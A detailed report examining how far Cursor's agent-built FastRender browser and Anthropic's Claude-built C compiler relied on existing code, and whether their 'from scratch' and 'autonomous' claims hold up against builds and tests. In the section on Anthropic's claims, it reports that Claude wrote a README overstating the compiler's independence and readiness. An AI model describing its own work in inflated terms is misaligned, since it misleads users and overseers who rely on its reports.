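# Cursor's AI-built web browser and Anthropic's AI-built C compiler: how far they relied on existing open-source code

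## The two projects and the software they set out to write

FastRender is a web browser, and Claude's C Compiler (CCC) is a compiler for the C programming language. AI systems wrote most of the code for both. Cursor, which makes an AI-assisted code editor, released FastRender in January 2026. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, released CCC in February. Both companies described the work as "from scratch". Programmers who examined the released code found existing open-source libraries in the browser and found that the compiler project relied in several ways on GCC, the long-established compiler usually used to build Linux. People have since disputed how much each project borrowed and how much the borrowing matters.

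Wilson Lin, an engineer at Cursor, began the browser, FastRender, around November 2025 as a side project to test the newest models on a much harder task than usual. Cursor made it official research once it looked as if many copies of a model could work on it together, according to Simon Willison's interview with Lin, *Wilson Lin on FastRender* (2026). The main run lasted close to a week, and Lin's *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* reports that it produced over a million lines of code in 1,000 files. The compiler was smaller, at about 100,000 lines. Nicholas Carlini, a researcher on Anthropic's Safeguards team, ran 16 copies of Claude Opus 4.6 for two weeks to produce it, which cost just under $20,000 in model fees, as he reported in *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*.

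Both projects were experiments, not attempts to make a product. Lin told Willison that he never meant the browser for real use and was studying how large groups of agents behave. Carlini had also given the compiler task to earlier Claude 4 models to find out where each one failed. Newer models have since replaced the ones both men used.

### Agents, harnesses and repositories

A language model by itself takes in text and returns text, and it keeps no memory between requests. A program turns the model into an agent by calling it repeatedly and letting it act between calls. Willison's definition in *What is agentic engineering?* is that agents "run tools in a loop to achieve a goal". His *How coding agents work* describes the loop. The program sends the model a goal and a list of tools, such as one that runs a command on the computer. If the reply requests a tool, the program runs it, adds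 the result to the conversation and sends the whole conversation back. This repeats until the model answers without requesting a tool. A coding agent has a tool that executes code, so the program adds error messages and failed tests to the conversation and the model can try again.

The program around the model is called the harness. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* uses the term for whatever enables a model to act as an agent, including processing inputs, organising tool calls and returning results. When many agents work on one project, the harness also starts them, keeps two of them from doing the same job, runs tests and merges the work. Carlini's harness was a short loop that started a new Claude session whenever the last one finished. Lin's was more elaborate, with some agents planning tasks and others carrying them out.

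A repository is a project's files together with the history of changes to them, usually kept with a program called Git and often published on the website GitHub. Each recorded set of changes is called a commit and has a name, a date and a short message. FastRender has nearly 30,000 commits. Outsiders can use the history to go back to any commit, try to build the program as it stood then, and look up which account made the change.

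In continuous integration (CI), programmers commit code often to a shared repository, and a server builds and tests each commit to catch errors early, according to GitHub's *Continuous integration*. Carlini added a CI system late in his project, after new features had begun to break old ones.

A dependency is code written by others that a program needs to build or run. Both projects are written in Rust, where a file named Cargo.toml lists the libraries a program uses and a tool called Cargo fetches them. Programmers can also copy a library's source code into their own repository and edit it there, which is called vendoring. A simple line count won't separate vendored code from the project's own. Some dependencies don't appear in a list of libraries. For instance, a compiler might use another compiler installed on the same machine for part of its work, and someone would have to read the code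 or watch it run to find out.

### From a web page to an image on the screen

Take this page:

```html
<style>p { color: red }</style>
<p>Hello <b>world</b></p>
<script>document.querySelector("b").textContent = "reader"</script>
```

A browser's rendering engine turns this text into an image. MDN's *Populating the page*, a reference article for web developers, breaks the work into stages.

The engine first parses the HTML, the language of the tags in angle brackets. It builds a tree called the Document Object Model (DOM), in which the paragraph holds the text "Hello" and a bold element, and the bold element holds "world". It also parses the CSS, the styling language inside the style tag, and gets one rule that makes paragraphs red.

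The browser then works out which styles apply to each element. The rule matches the paragraph but not the bold element, which inherits its colour from the paragraph and gets its heavy lettering from the browser's default style sheet. That style sheet also hides the script element, though it remains in the tree.

Next, layout gives each visible element a position and a size. For "Hello world", the engine has to measure the letters in the chosen font and check whether both words fit on one line. If they don't, the paragraph grows taller and anything below it moves down. In *Inside look at modern web browser (part 3)*, Mariko Kosaka of the Chrome team calls layout challenging even for the simplest pages. Real pages can also have columns, grids, floating boxes and text in several writing directions.

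In the painting stage, the engine makes a list of drawing steps, such as background first and then text, and turns it into coloured pixels. The order matters where elements overlap.

The script is written in JavaScript, the web's programming language. It runs during parsing, earlier than its place in this account suggests. The parser stops while a script like this one runs, because the script can change the tree. This one replaces "world" with "reader", so the greeting on the finished page is addressed to the reader. Running it takes a JavaScript engine, a large piece of software with its own parser and its own way of executing programs.

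Browser developers can write some of these stages and import others. Servo, an open-source engine that Mozilla Research started in 2012, is a well-known source of parts and is also written in Rust. The project moved to the Linux Foundation in 2020 and to Linux Foundation Europe in 2023. Linux Foundation Europe (2023) said at the time that Firefox had adopted major components of Servo and that several of its parsers and lower-level libraries had become foundational for Rust programmers generally. So a Rust project can use Servo's CSS parser without including the rest of the engine.

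### From C source to a running program

A compiler's work also falls into stages. This C program prints the number 2026:

```c
#include <stdio.h>
#define YEAR 2026
int main(void) {
    printf("%d\n", YEAR);
    return 0;
}
```

GCC's manual lists four stages of compilation, which always run in the same order. GCC has an option to stop after each of the first three, so anyone can inspect that stage's output.

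Preprocessing handles the lines that start with a hash sign. The preprocessor replaces the first line with the contents of stdio.h, which describes the printing function `printf`, and replaces each YEAR with 2026. The `-E` option stops the compiler after this step.

Compilation proper translates the result into assembly language, a readable listing of instructions for one type of processor. The `-S` option stops the process after this step. On an ordinary Linux PC, one of the lines may be `movl $2026, %esi`, which puts the number 2026 into a register, a small storage slot in the processor, from which `printf` will read it.

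The assembler, the last step run with `-c`, turns the listing into machine code. That one line becomes five bytes, BE EA 07 00 00 in hexadecimal. The program doesn't contain the code for `printf`, so the assembler leaves a gap at the call and records which function is missing.

The linker joins files like this one with each other and with libraries. Here it connects the `printf` call to the function's code in the standard C library and produces a file that the computer can run.

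People use the word "compiler" both for the second stage and for the whole chain. The `gcc` command normally runs all four stages, as GCC's documentation explains, but it calls separate programs to do so, including an assembler named `as` and a linker named `ld`. Someone can therefore write a new compiler for the second stage alone and keep using the existing assembler and linker.

GCC began as the compiler for GNU, a project to build an operating system entirely out of free software. Its name first stood for GNU C Compiler and now stands for GNU Compiler Collection, because it handles several other languages, according to GCC's announcement of version 16.1 (2026). Work on it goes back to 1987, and thousands of people have contributed, according to harshanu.space's *CCC vs GCC* (2026). The Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, uses extensions to C that are specific to GCC.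 A new compiler must accept those extensions as well as standard C to build Linux, so Carlini asked for one that was compatible with GCC.

### Hard to write, easy to check

Human teams have needed a long time to write software like this. R&D World reported that a small team built Netscape, an early browser, in about six months in the 1990s, and that the first version of Chrome took an initially small team about 29 months. The web has grown a lot since then, and Chrome now has a team of engineers just for layout. Compilers are hard because one wrong step can silently produce wrong programs for everybody who uses them, whereas most applications can live with some bugs, as Chris Lattner argued in *The Claude C Compiler* (2026). Lattner started LLVM and Clang, the main open-source alternative to GCC. The assembler and linker are also hard to write. harshanu.space's reviewer points out that ordinary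 PC processors have thousands of instruction variants with complicated encoding rules, and that a single wrong bit changes what the processor does.

Yet both men picked these targets largely because an agent can find out fairly quickly whether it has got something right. Public standards specify in great detail what a browser should do. The HTML standard even defines how browsers should handle faulty pages, such as one where a bold tag is closed before the italic tag inside it. FastRender's repository includes the HTML, CSS and JavaScript standards so that agents could read them while working. Lin also liked that anyone can see how well a browser works by looking at the page it draws.

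Public test suites also exist for both browsers and compilers. Developers from Apple, Google, Microsoft, Mozilla and other organisations maintain the web-platform-tests suite, which runs in every browser so that different browsers treat the same page alike. In *WPT*, Boaz Sender (2024) counted 56,552 tests in it, with 1.8 million subtests. Shortly before Cursor's announcement, Willison had predicted that someone would build a browser mostly with AI by 2029, and he called such suites the "cheat code" for doing it. For the compiler, Carlini used public suites that included GCC's "torture" tests, and he had his agents compile existing programs such as the database SQLite. Developers can also use an established compiler as an oracle, or trusted reference, by compiling the same source with both compilers and comparing how the resulting programs behave.

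Software with detailed standards and big test suites has them because people have written that kind of software many times already, and much of the earlier code is open source. An agent can import that code, and a model may also have learned from it in training.

### January and February 2026

Cursor published Lin's post on 14 January, with a link to the code. Michael Truell, the company's chief executive, promoted the browser in posts on X, which the column *Cursor is better at marketing than coding* quotes. Two days later a programmer writing as embedding-shapes replied with *Cursor's latest "browser experiment" implied success without evidence* (2026), which reported that the code did not compile.

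Cursor then repaired the build and added instructions. By 19 January Willison had followed them on a Mac and got a working browser window, as he described in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* (2026). His interview with Lin came out on 23 January, the same day Fortune (2026) covered the experiment. Meanwhile, embedding-shapes had set out to do better and produced a much smaller browser in three days with a single agent. Willison reviewed it in *One Human + One Agent = One Browser From Scratch* (2026) on 27 January.

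On 5 February Cursor published a longer account by Lin, *Towards self-driving codebases*, which described how the harness had developed and what the instructions to the agents had left out. Carlini's post on the compiler appeared the same day. Willison noted in his comments on *The Claude C Compiler* (2026) that Opus 4.6 was brand new at the time. An outside review on harshanu.space, dated 8 February, compared CCC with GCC on the Linux kernel and SQLite. Another, by Lattner, covered the code and its design and came out on 18 February.

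### The order of the checks

Checking a claim like Cursor's or Anthropic's starts with its exact wording, since "from scratch" could rule out all outside code or only a ready-made engine. Someone then has to build and run the released code before it is worth tracing what the program borrowed. For FastRender, tracing means going through its libraries, and for CCC it means finding every use of GCC. Code that the agents wrote themselves may still closely follow code from a model's training, so that needs a separate check, as does the share of the work that people did. The next step is to assess the quality of the finished software. The last is to compare it with other projects, which helps separate what the agents added from what anyone could have got by combining existing parts.

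## What was claimed, and what the words commit the claimant to

Each company gave more than one account of its project. Lin described the browser in Cursor's blog post, and Truell, the company's chief executive, described it in stronger terms on X. Anthropic published a blog post by Carlini and a README, the introductory file of a repository. Claude wrote almost all of the README. The accounts differ enough that checking one may not settle whether another is true.

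### What Cursor wrote

Lin's blog post was mostly about getting many agents to cooperate, with only a few sentences on the browser. He wrote that Cursor had pointed its system at "an ambitious goal: building a web browser from scratch". He gave the running time and the line count, linked to the code, showed a short video and called such work "extremely difficult". Read literally, "from scratch" describes the goal, and Lin never wrote that the agents had reached it. He named no libraries and listed nothing the browser couldn't do. He also didn't say whether the browser had passed any checks or needed review, though he was more forthcoming about other experiments in the same post. For instance, he wrote that the agents' conversion of Cursor's own code to a different web framework had passed early checks but "still needs careful review".

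Truell's post on X began "We built a browser with GPT-5.2 in Cursor", naming the OpenAI model that the agents ran on. He wrote that the code was more than three million lines long and that the system had run "uninterrupted for one week". He described the rendering engine as "from-scratch in Rust", with HTML parsing, the CSS cascade (which settles conflicts between style rules), layout, text shaping (choosing and placing the letter forms), painting, and "a custom JS VM" (a JavaScript engine). "It kind of works!" he wrote, adding that the browser still had issues and was very far from matching the engines behind Safari and Chrome, but that simple websites rendered "quickly and largely correctly".

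Truell committed himself to much more than Lin did. If a browser kind of works, other people should be able to start it and open a simple page. Readers can also check his list of parts against the source code, and if someone else wrote the HTML parser, that item would be wrong even if the rest was original. But he claimed that only the rendering engine was from scratch, so using a library to open a window or fetch files over the network wouldn't contradict his claim. His version probably reached far more people than the blog post did. Goldman (2026) reported in *Cursor used a swarm of AI agents powered by OpenAI*, published in Fortune, that Truell's version had over 6 million views.

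### What Anthropic wrote

Carlini asked his agents for a "from-scratch optimizing compiler with no dependencies". He wrote that the resulting compiler "depends only on the Rust standard library", the basic library that comes with the language. He also called it a clean-room implementation because Claude had no internet access while writing it, though critics use that term more strictly. According to Carlini, the compiler could build a version of Linux that boots on three families of processor, and it passed 99% of the tests in most compiler test suites.

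He then listed what the compiler couldn't do. It called GCC for a small piece of 16-bit code that an ordinary PC needs to start Linux. Its own assembler and linker were still buggy, so he had used GCC's in the demonstration video. It failed on some projects, and its code was less efficient than what GCC produces with all optimisations turned off. He wrote that it was "not yet a drop-in replacement for a real compiler". Earlier in the post, he had explained how the agents used GCC to find their mistakes when compiling the kernel.

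This list is hard to reconcile with "no dependencies" unless the phrase refers only to building the compiler. Cargo needs no outside library to do that, which is what Carlini's sentence about the standard library means. But the compiler he demonstrated still needed parts of GCC to do its job. The sentence about the standard library would mislead only readers who stopped before the list of limits.

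Anthropic's README, *CCC — Claude's C Compiler*, claims more than Carlini did. As of April 2026, it describes the compiler as "written entirely from scratch" and lists the assembler and linker among the parts Claude implemented. According to the README, the compiler produces finished Linux programs "without any external toolchain" and "works as a drop-in GCC replacement", which is close to the opposite of what Carlini wrote in February. This is partly because the README is later. Carlini had said he would keep Claude working on the limitations, and by April the built-in assembler and linker were the default, with GCC available as an option.

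Some of this may also be because Claude Opus 4.6 wrote all of the README except one paragraph. In that paragraph, a human warns that nobody has validated the code for correctness, recommends against using it, and says the documentation "may be wrong and make claims that are false". Anthropic published the file under its own name, so the claims are Anthropic's, but the warning makes them weak evidence. Someone checking the project would do better to treat them as a list of things to test.

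### Browser figures that disagree

Cursor's staff gave different numbers for the browser on different occasions. *Cursor is using AI to build the next Cursor* (Buntz, 2026) reports that Jordan Topoleski, the company's chief operating officer, spoke of 1.3 million lines in six days at an event in 2026. The Decoder added figures for how long the work took, in *Cursor's agent swarm tackles one of software's hardest problems*, and for the rate of commits, in *Cursor's agent swarm suggests cheaper models can handle most coding*.

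| Quantity | Figure | Who gave it |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | over 1 million, in 1,000 files | Lin, 14 January |
| | over 3 million, in thousands of files | Truell on X, January |
| | about 1.6 million | Willison, 27 January |
| | about 1.3 million | Topoleski, in Buntz, April |
| | 3.16 million, in 5,732 Rust files | Buntz, April |
| Agents at once | hundreds | Lin, 14 January |
| | about 2,000 at the peak | Lin to Willison, 23 January |
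| Commits per hour | "thousands" | Lin to Willison, 23 January |
| | about 1,000 | The Decoder, later in 2026 |
| Time taken | close to a week | Lin, 14 January |
| | six days | Topoleski, in Buntz, April |
| | both "nearly a week" and "several weeks" | The Decoder, January |

Most of these differences have an innocent explanation. The week was the longest unbroken run, while the whole research project took about three weeks, as Lin told Willison. He also said that one large machine ran about 300 agents and that Cursor later split the browser into several streams of work, each with its own machine. So "hundreds" of agents fits one machine, and 2,000 agents would need about seven. Lin's "over 1 million" lines fits both 1.3 and 1.6 million, especially since agents were still adding to the browser in late January.

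The figure of three million lines is more of a problem. Buntz's count of 3.16 million includes vendored code from other projects, test files, the agents' scratch notes and generated documentation. Truell didn't say how he had counted, but a total that close suggests he also included nearly everything in the repository. If Topoleski's 1.3 million is roughly what the agents wrote, they wrote about 41% of Buntz's total. Three million may well be the size of the repository, but in a post about a from-scratch engine, most readers would take it as the amount of new code.

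Neither commit rate can be an average for the week unless it includes commits that never reached the public repository. At 1,000 commits an hour, a 168-hour week would produce 168,000, but the published history has fewer than 30,000, or fewer than 180 an hour. If the figures count only published commits, they must describe short bursts. Lin was speaking from memory and said "I believe" when he gave his figure.

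### Senses of "from scratch"

In its strictest sense, "from scratch" means no outside code at all. No program for an ordinary computer meets that standard, because every such program needs at least an operating system. The browser that embedding-shapes made in reply to Cursor came fairly close. It used no Rust libraries but relied on Windows, macOS or Linux to handle images and text, which Willison considered reasonable.

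Carlini's standard allowed only the library that comes with the programming language. Anyone can quickly check this in the project's list of dependencies, though the list doesn't show whether the program calls other software when it runs. According to the README, CCC also needs the usual Linux header files and C libraries on the user's computer. This only slightly weakens the claim, since C programs normally need those with any compiler.

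A different approach is to allow libraries except for the functions that make the program what it is. Rašić (2026), in *AI is building me a web browser*, set such rules for a browser he had Claude write in autumn 2026. Claude could use general-purpose libraries, for example to decode images, but it couldn't copy code from existing browsers or use a finished engine. It had to write anything specific to browsers itself and keep a public record of every source it drew on. It could still run a test page in Chromium, the open-source project behind Chrome, and imitate what it observed. These rules leave some borderline cases because someone has to decide what is specific to browsers. For FastRender, Truell had more or less decided this already by listing the parts of the engine.

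Lin proposed another standard after critics had gone through FastRender's libraries. He suggested that a from-scratch browser may use any library that other major browsers use, such as OpenSSL for encryption, libpng for images, HarfBuzz for text shaping and Skia for drawing. This is somewhat reasonable, since few people would fault Chrome for using a shared image decoder. But it would also let a project import major components of Servo, because Firefox contains them. The standard also conflicts with Truell's post, which listed text shaping among the from-scratch parts, although FastRender uses HarfBuzz for it.

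The timing also weakens Lin's proposal. Lin said in the interview with Willison that he had never told the agents which parts to write themselves, and that they had used libraries for some work they perhaps should have done. So the agents broke no rule when they imported a library, and "from scratch" had no agreed meaning inside the project when Cursor announced the browser.

People also use "from scratch" for any project that starts from an empty repository. Lin's blog post fits that reading, but nearly every program would meet that standard, including one that consists mostly of other people's libraries. Truell's wording claims more. He wrote that the engine was from scratch and then named its parts, which in effect says that no library does the work of those parts. Cursor was more exact about its next project, a version of the database SQLite. Lin's *Agent swarms and the new model economics*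 says the agents had to write it "from scratch, in Rust, from nothing but its documentation", which at least states what they had to work from.

### Senses of "autonomous"

The word "autonomous" can also be read narrowly or broadly. In the narrowest sense, it means that nobody steers the agents during a run. Lin claimed this for FastRender, and the design of his harness supports the claim. He told Willison that once a run had its instructions, a person could only stop it. People could still change the instructions between runs, and Lin wrote that getting good behaviour from the agents had taken "extensive experimentation" with their prompts.

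"Autonomous" could also mean that people edited none of the code. Anthropic claimed this outright in the README's one human-written paragraph, where it named Claude as the author of "100% of the code and documentation" apart from that paragraph. Cursor came close to this claim when Lin credited the agents with writing over a million lines, but he never wrote that people had edited none of the code.

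The most demanding sense is that people contribute no technical ideas, which Carlini didn't claim. He specified some of the compiler's design, including its internal representation of programs, and wrote that most of his effort had gone into the tests and the rest of the agents' environment. According to a line introducing his post, Anthropic set Claude to work "and then (mostly) walked away". That is a loose description of someone who kept designing new tests as the agents made mistakes, though "mostly" allows for this.

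Even someone who tries to contribute nothing technical may find it hard. Rašić told Claude only which websites should work in his browser. When it asked him a technical question, he always told it to do whatever it recommended. Within days, however, its sub-agents were editing the same files and spending much of their time on the conflicts, so he ordered it to use one agent at a time. He reasonably counts that as project management, but it was also a human decision about how to build the software, and he reports that the work went smoothly afterwards.

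### Implied success

embedding-shapes accused Cursor of giving a false impression without making a false statement. The argument rests on how Lin's blog post fits together. Lin announced the goal of building a browser, gave impressive quantities, showed a video, stressed how difficult the task was and drew an optimistic conclusion about adding more agents. Most readers would gather that the browser worked. Yet Lin never wrote that it did, and he gave no build instructions and identified no version that other people could run. Since Cursor had never explicitly claimed a working browser, embedding-shapes conceded, nobody could accuse it of lying. The standard that embedding-shapes proposed was low: the code should compile, and the browser should display a trivial page.

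The critic, embedding-shapes, also changed the wording of the article. Its published revision history shows several corrections on 16 January, the day it appeared. embedding-shapes initially wrote of going back through the browser's commit history without finding any version that compiled cleanly. Later that day, embedding-shapes changed the sentence to specify the last 100 commits and linked to the results. The article still includes the claim that the browser seemingly never built at all, which is a lot to infer from 100 of nearly 30,000 commits.

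The argument is sound as a reading of the blog post, but embedding-shapes did not discuss Truell's post. Truell wrote that Cursor had built a browser and that it kind of worked, which stated what Lin had left unsaid. People who read both posts would naturally use Truell's statement to fill the gap in Lin's. Cursor's public position as a whole therefore included an explicit claim that someone could test by running the code.

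Lin replied on X that the repository was a "live incubator" for the harness and that Cursor had published it because the early results were exciting. He said there, and also told Willison, that Cursor was not trying to make a browser for other people to use for the time being. This explains why the browser was so rough, but embedding-shapes had complained that readers couldn't check the result, not that it was rough, and had written that nobody expected the next Chrome. Calling the project research doesn't answer that complaint, because researchers usually have to let others check their results. Lin gave the plain assessment missing from the announcement in a later post on SQLite, where he wrote that the browser "succeeded as a proof of concept, but fell far short of polished software".

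### How the press told it

News coverage of the browser tended to leave out the hedges. The Decoder called it "a working browser" in its headline and credited it with its own rendering engine. The article took the visible glitches on the pages as a sign that Cursor had used no existing engine. Glitches are some evidence against a simple copy of Chrome's or Firefox's engine, but a browser with many glitches can still use other people's code for parsing or layout. The article also relied on Willison's favourable opinion, but omitted his remarks in the same post that the project's automatic builds had been failing and that the repository had at first come without build instructions.

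Fortune claimed in its headline that the agents built and ran the browser "with no human help", a stronger claim than any in Lin's post. In the article, Goldman wrote that the browser only half-worked, and she quoted Jonas Nelle, a Cursor engineer who wouldn't "download it and delete Chrome today". She also raised cost and security. But she didn't mention the libraries or the failed builds, although embedding-shapes had published a week earlier.

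By April the tone had become more skeptical. After relaying Topoleski's account of a browser built from nothing, Buntz added "Kind of" and wrote that the "from scratch" label "comes with asterisks". But he slightly overstated the browser's reliance on existing code by writing that it uses the Servo engine. It uses several of Servo's libraries, not the whole engine.

Reporters were more careful with the compiler from the start. InfoQ's headline was *Sixteen Claude Agents Built a C Compiler without Human Intervention... Almost*, and ITdaily's was *Team of AI Agents Builds an (Almost) Autonomous, (Almost) Perfectly Functioning C Compiler*. This was probably partly because Carlini stated his reservations in his post, while reporters covering the browser had to find the problems themselves or hear of them from critics. The articles were less careful than the headlines. ITdaily called the compiler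 "complete", though Carlini had written that its assembler and linker weren't ready. InfoQ explained how the agents tested their work against GCC but left out that the compiler also called GCC to build Linux for PCs.

InfoQ also collected reactions from X, including Steve Sinofsky's response to people who wrote that Claude did in two weeks what took human engineers 37 years, roughly the age of GCC. Carlini never made that claim in his post. Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive, answered that GCC had fully worked in 1987 for the C language of the time, and that its developers spent the following decades keeping up with new processors, libraries and changes to the language.

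## Building and running the released code

The easiest way to check a claim about software is to build the program and give it the simplest possible input. For a browser, that might be a page with one paragraph, and for a C compiler, it is usually Hello World, a short program that prints a greeting. The check takes minutes or hours, and testers don't have to read or judge the code.

Testers need to say exactly what they built. A busy repository can change many times an hour, so two people who download it on different days may be testing different programs. The result can also depend on the operating system, the build options and the other software installed on the machine. For instance, CCC could compile Hello World on some versions of Linux but not on others.

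### FastRender's failed builds

When embedding-shapes tried to build FastRender in mid-January, the build failed with 34 errors. The Rust compiler also gave 94 warnings, which mark code that looks doubtful but still compiles. embedding-shapes then ran `cargo check` on each of the last 100 commits, and all of them failed. This command looks for errors without producing a finished program, so it is faster than a full build.

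At the week-long run's average of under 180 published commits an hour, the agents would make 100 commits in a little over half an hour. The test therefore shows that the browser didn't build around the time of the announcement, but it gives little information about the weeks before. Cursor's demonstration video suggests that the browser had built successfully at some point.

The project's CI was also failing, and recent pull requests (proposed sets of changes) had gone into the main version anyway. This is weaker evidence than the `cargo check` results because CI can fail for reasons unrelated to the program. According to embedding-shapes, some runs had failed because of errors in the CI configuration files. In a spreadsheet project from the same series of experiments, a programmer counted 247 successful runs out of 160,469 and attributed the failures to a spending limit.

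Willison later argued that people had misread the browser's CI failures. In a discussion lumpa had started about Willison's interview, Willison wrote that the project could build "the whole time" and that the agents were constantly compiling it and fixing errors. He was probably right about the agents. Lin reported that hundreds of agents compiling at once had put a heavy load on the machine's disk, which contradicts embedding-shapes's guess that they never ran `cargo build` or `cargo check`. But misread CI failures can't explain the 100 failed commits, because embedding-shapes had run the compiler on them directly.

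Both accounts make more sense if they concern different copies of the code. Lin explained in February that each worker agent had its own copy of the repository. One agent could rename a function and compile its copy without errors while another added a call to the old name in its own copy. Both copies would build, but the merged version wouldn't, and outsiders could only download the merged version.

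That version was at least close to working. Soon after the announcement, one programmer spent about two hours fixing compile errors and other bugs and got it to run, though some pages took a minute to load. Cursor also merged its own fixes. The first commit to pass `cargo check` after the 100 failures dates from 2:15 a.m. Pacific time on 16 January, less than two days after the announcement.

### What the repaired browser displayed

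By 19 January, *FastRender*, the repository's README under Lin's GitHub name, wilsonzlin, included build instructions for Linux on ordinary PC processors and for Macs with Apple's own chips. The instructions came with a warning that the code "may not be in a stable state". Anyone who followed them got the newest version rather than a fixed commit, so a later change could break the build again.

Willison needed only a few commands to download the repository, fetch a JavaScript component from a separate one, and build and start the browser on his Mac. In his comments on Lin's post, he reported that Google's homepage looked mostly correct, but the buttons had the wrong styling and a huge plus icon floated near one of them. His own blog was readable, although a closing quotation mark appeared several times instead of once. The browser's own controls looked neat apart from a garbled tab name.

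Both pages were more complicated than a trivial one, so this result meets the standard that embedding-shapes had set. Another Mac user also got the browser to build and run but called it "tragically broken" and couldn't get it to display an Apple page from Cursor's promotional material. He suspected that Cursor had used a different build for the promotion, which is hard to rule out without a commit number.

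In the interview Willison published on 23 January, Lin showed him the project's GitHub page, Wikipedia and CNN in FastRender. Willison found all three usable, "if a little slow to display". Lin had to use pages that work without JavaScript because the browser couldn't run it. An agent had disabled the JavaScript engine with a feature flag, a setting that turns part of a program on or off, because other agents were still writing it. A user who opened the Acid3 test page in FastRender saw a request to enable JavaScript.

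With JavaScript off, the browser would show "Hello world" for the three-line example page at the start of this account and never replace "world" with "reader". Wikipedia and news sites are affected less because they send most of their text as ordinary HTML. A map or an online word processor would be close to useless because it relies on scripts for nearly everything. Truell had listed a custom JavaScript engine among the browser's parts, and code for one existed, but the version people could try in January didn't use it, so nobody could check that part of his claim just by using the browser.

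### The errors Lin allowed

Lin had deliberately let the agents commit code with small errors. He said that requiring every commit to be completely correct slowed the system down badly. A single typo, or a change to a function that other code relied on, could stop all the work, because many agents would leave their own tasks and get in each other's way trying to fix the same error. When Lin allowed some errors, agents could carry on and leave a problem to whichever agent was responsible for it. He told Willison that this led to "a stable rate of errors" rather than a build-up, and that most errors lasted only a few commits.

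Code with a stable error rate can still almost never compile. If errors appear randomly and independently, and three are present on average, the Poisson distribution implies that the code is free of errors e⁻³ of the time, or about 5%. With an average of five, this falls to 0.7%, even if agents fix each error within minutes. This fits Lin's description of the code as "perhaps rarely completely clean". Such low rates also make 100 failures in a row much less surprising, especially as neighbouring commits often share the same error. But they are hard to reconcile with Willison's statement that the project could build the whole time.

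The trade-off seems reasonable during a run. Human teams also work on unfinished code, and hundreds of agents waiting for one correction would waste a lot of money. In a later run, the agents reorganised the browser into many smaller parts, which left the repository "heavily broken". Lin reported that they got it back towards working code within a few days. This is only his account, but it suggests that agents can recover from a badly broken state and that errors needn't accumulate.

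However, the trade-off doesn't explain why Cursor announced the browser without a version that built. Letting errors through saves time while agents are working, but someone can still repair one copy at the end. Lin accepted this in February, when he wrote that such a system needs a "green" branch, a separate line of the code that always passes its tests. An agent would regularly copy the project to that branch and fix whatever was broken before a release. This would have taken little work compared with a week of work by hundreds of agents. An outsider did something similar in about two hours.

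### Why Hello World failed in CCC

CCC had trouble with an even simpler test, the example in its README. Within hours of CCC's release, a user who had tried the example opened the repository's first issue, or problem report, titled "Hello world does not compile". According to harshanu.space's reviewer, the example failed on new installations of Fedora and Ubuntu, two common versions of Linux, although GCC compiled it. The issue drew 288 thumbs-up reactions and more than 200 comments, many of them jokes.

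Hello World starts by including stdio.h, which comes from the C library. CCC found that file, but it couldn't find two others that stdio.h includes, stddef.h and stdarg.h. stddef.h defines basic types, such as the one for the size of an object, and stdarg.h lets functions such as `printf` take a varying number of arguments. Their contents depend on how a particular compiler handles these things, so they normally come with the compiler and not with the library. glibc is the C library that most Linux systems use, and its *Compiler features required by the GNU C Library* lists both files among those that a compiler must provide.

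CCC didn't have its own copies of these files and used the ones that come with GCC. It looked for them in a fixed list of folders. In *Fix #1*, figitaki (2026) found that the list covered only GCC versions 10 to 14. The newest Linux systems had GCC 15 or later, so CCC looked in folders that didn't exist. The agents may never have run into this problem. CCC identifies itself to other programs as GCC 14.2.0, which hints that the agents' machine had version 14, where Hello World would compile.

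figitaki proposed adding the folders for versions 15 and 16 on 6 February, the day after the release. Other users replied that this still wouldn't work on their systems. One had folders with full version numbers, such as 15.2.1, and another used NixOS, which arranges its files differently. figitaki had already mentioned a sturdier solution, which was to ask the installed GCC where its files were. Anthropic still hadn't merged the proposal by 30 April.

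People who defended the compiler thought the problem was minor. They argued that every compiler fails if headers aren't where it looks for them, and that this was only a prototype. Even an established compiler like Clang can have a similar problem. Its FAQ has an entry on errors about the same two missing files, though Clang comes with its own copies. Some critics seem to have read only the title of the issue and concluded that CCC couldn't compile any program.

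The bug was minor, as the defenders said. A few extra lines in a list of folders fixed it on many machines, and it had nothing to do with how well CCC translates C. But they were wrong to treat the missing headers as an ordinary installation problem. The user's files were in the right place, and CCC lacked two headers that a C compiler should supply. The developers could have included them, since CCC already comes with headers for some special processor instructions. Anthropic's *CCC* lists Linux system headers and a C library as requirements, but someone could install both and still not have the two files. CCC therefore also had a dependence on GCC that Anthropic hadn't listed.

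### Ordinary C programs

CCC did well on small programs when it could find the headers. *Evaluating Claude's C Compiler Against GCC* tested CCC, built with its default options, on Google Cloud Shell, a Linux computer used through a web browser. It compiled a series of short programs with both compilers and compared the results. The programs covered areas such as memory layout, macros, functions with varying numbers of arguments and several newer features of C. For valid programs, the output matched GCC's, including in unusual floating-point cases such as division by negative zero. CCC also correctly compiled and linked a program made of two source files that shared a variable.

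One test did crash, because a function called itself ten million times and ran out of memory for tracking the calls. The version compiled by GCC also crashed with optimisation off, so the fault wasn't specific to CCC.

CCC was much worse at rejecting faulty programs. The author gave both compilers six, and GCC objected to all of them. CCC caught a missing semicolon and an undeclared variable, but it silently accepted the other four:

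- a piece of text stored in a variable meant for a whole number
- a function call with too many arguments
- a function without a return type
- two conflicting definitions of the same variable

A test suite of only valid programs wouldn't reveal this weakness. Programmers rely on a compiler to catch such mistakes, so leaving them unreported matters more in practice than the Hello World failure, which was at least obvious.

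harshanu.space's reviewer tried something larger, the database SQLite. CCC compiled it, and the resulting program was extremely slow but gave the same answers to queries as GCC's version. It also passed five tests of difficult cases, including text in Unicode and a block of data one megabyte in size. This is independent support for one entry on Anthropic's long list of programs that CCC can build. Anthropic also reports that PostgreSQL, another database, passes all 237 of its regression tests when compiled with CCC, and that CCC has built more than 150 further projects.

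### The Linux kernel

Carlini's most striking claim was that CCC could build a bootable Linux 6.9 kernel. A compiler can produce a complete kernel file that crashes as soon as it starts, so a successful build doesn't show that the kernel boots. The reviewer at harshanu.space didn't get as far as booting.

The reviewer tried to build the same kernel version, with its default configuration for 64-bit PCs, on two virtual machines with identical specifications. On one, GCC built a working kernel file, which shows that the source code and settings were usable. On the other, CCC compiled all 2,844 C files with 96 warnings and no errors, but the build then stopped at the linking stage with about 40,784 errors. In each case, some part of the kernel referred to a name that the linker couldn't find.

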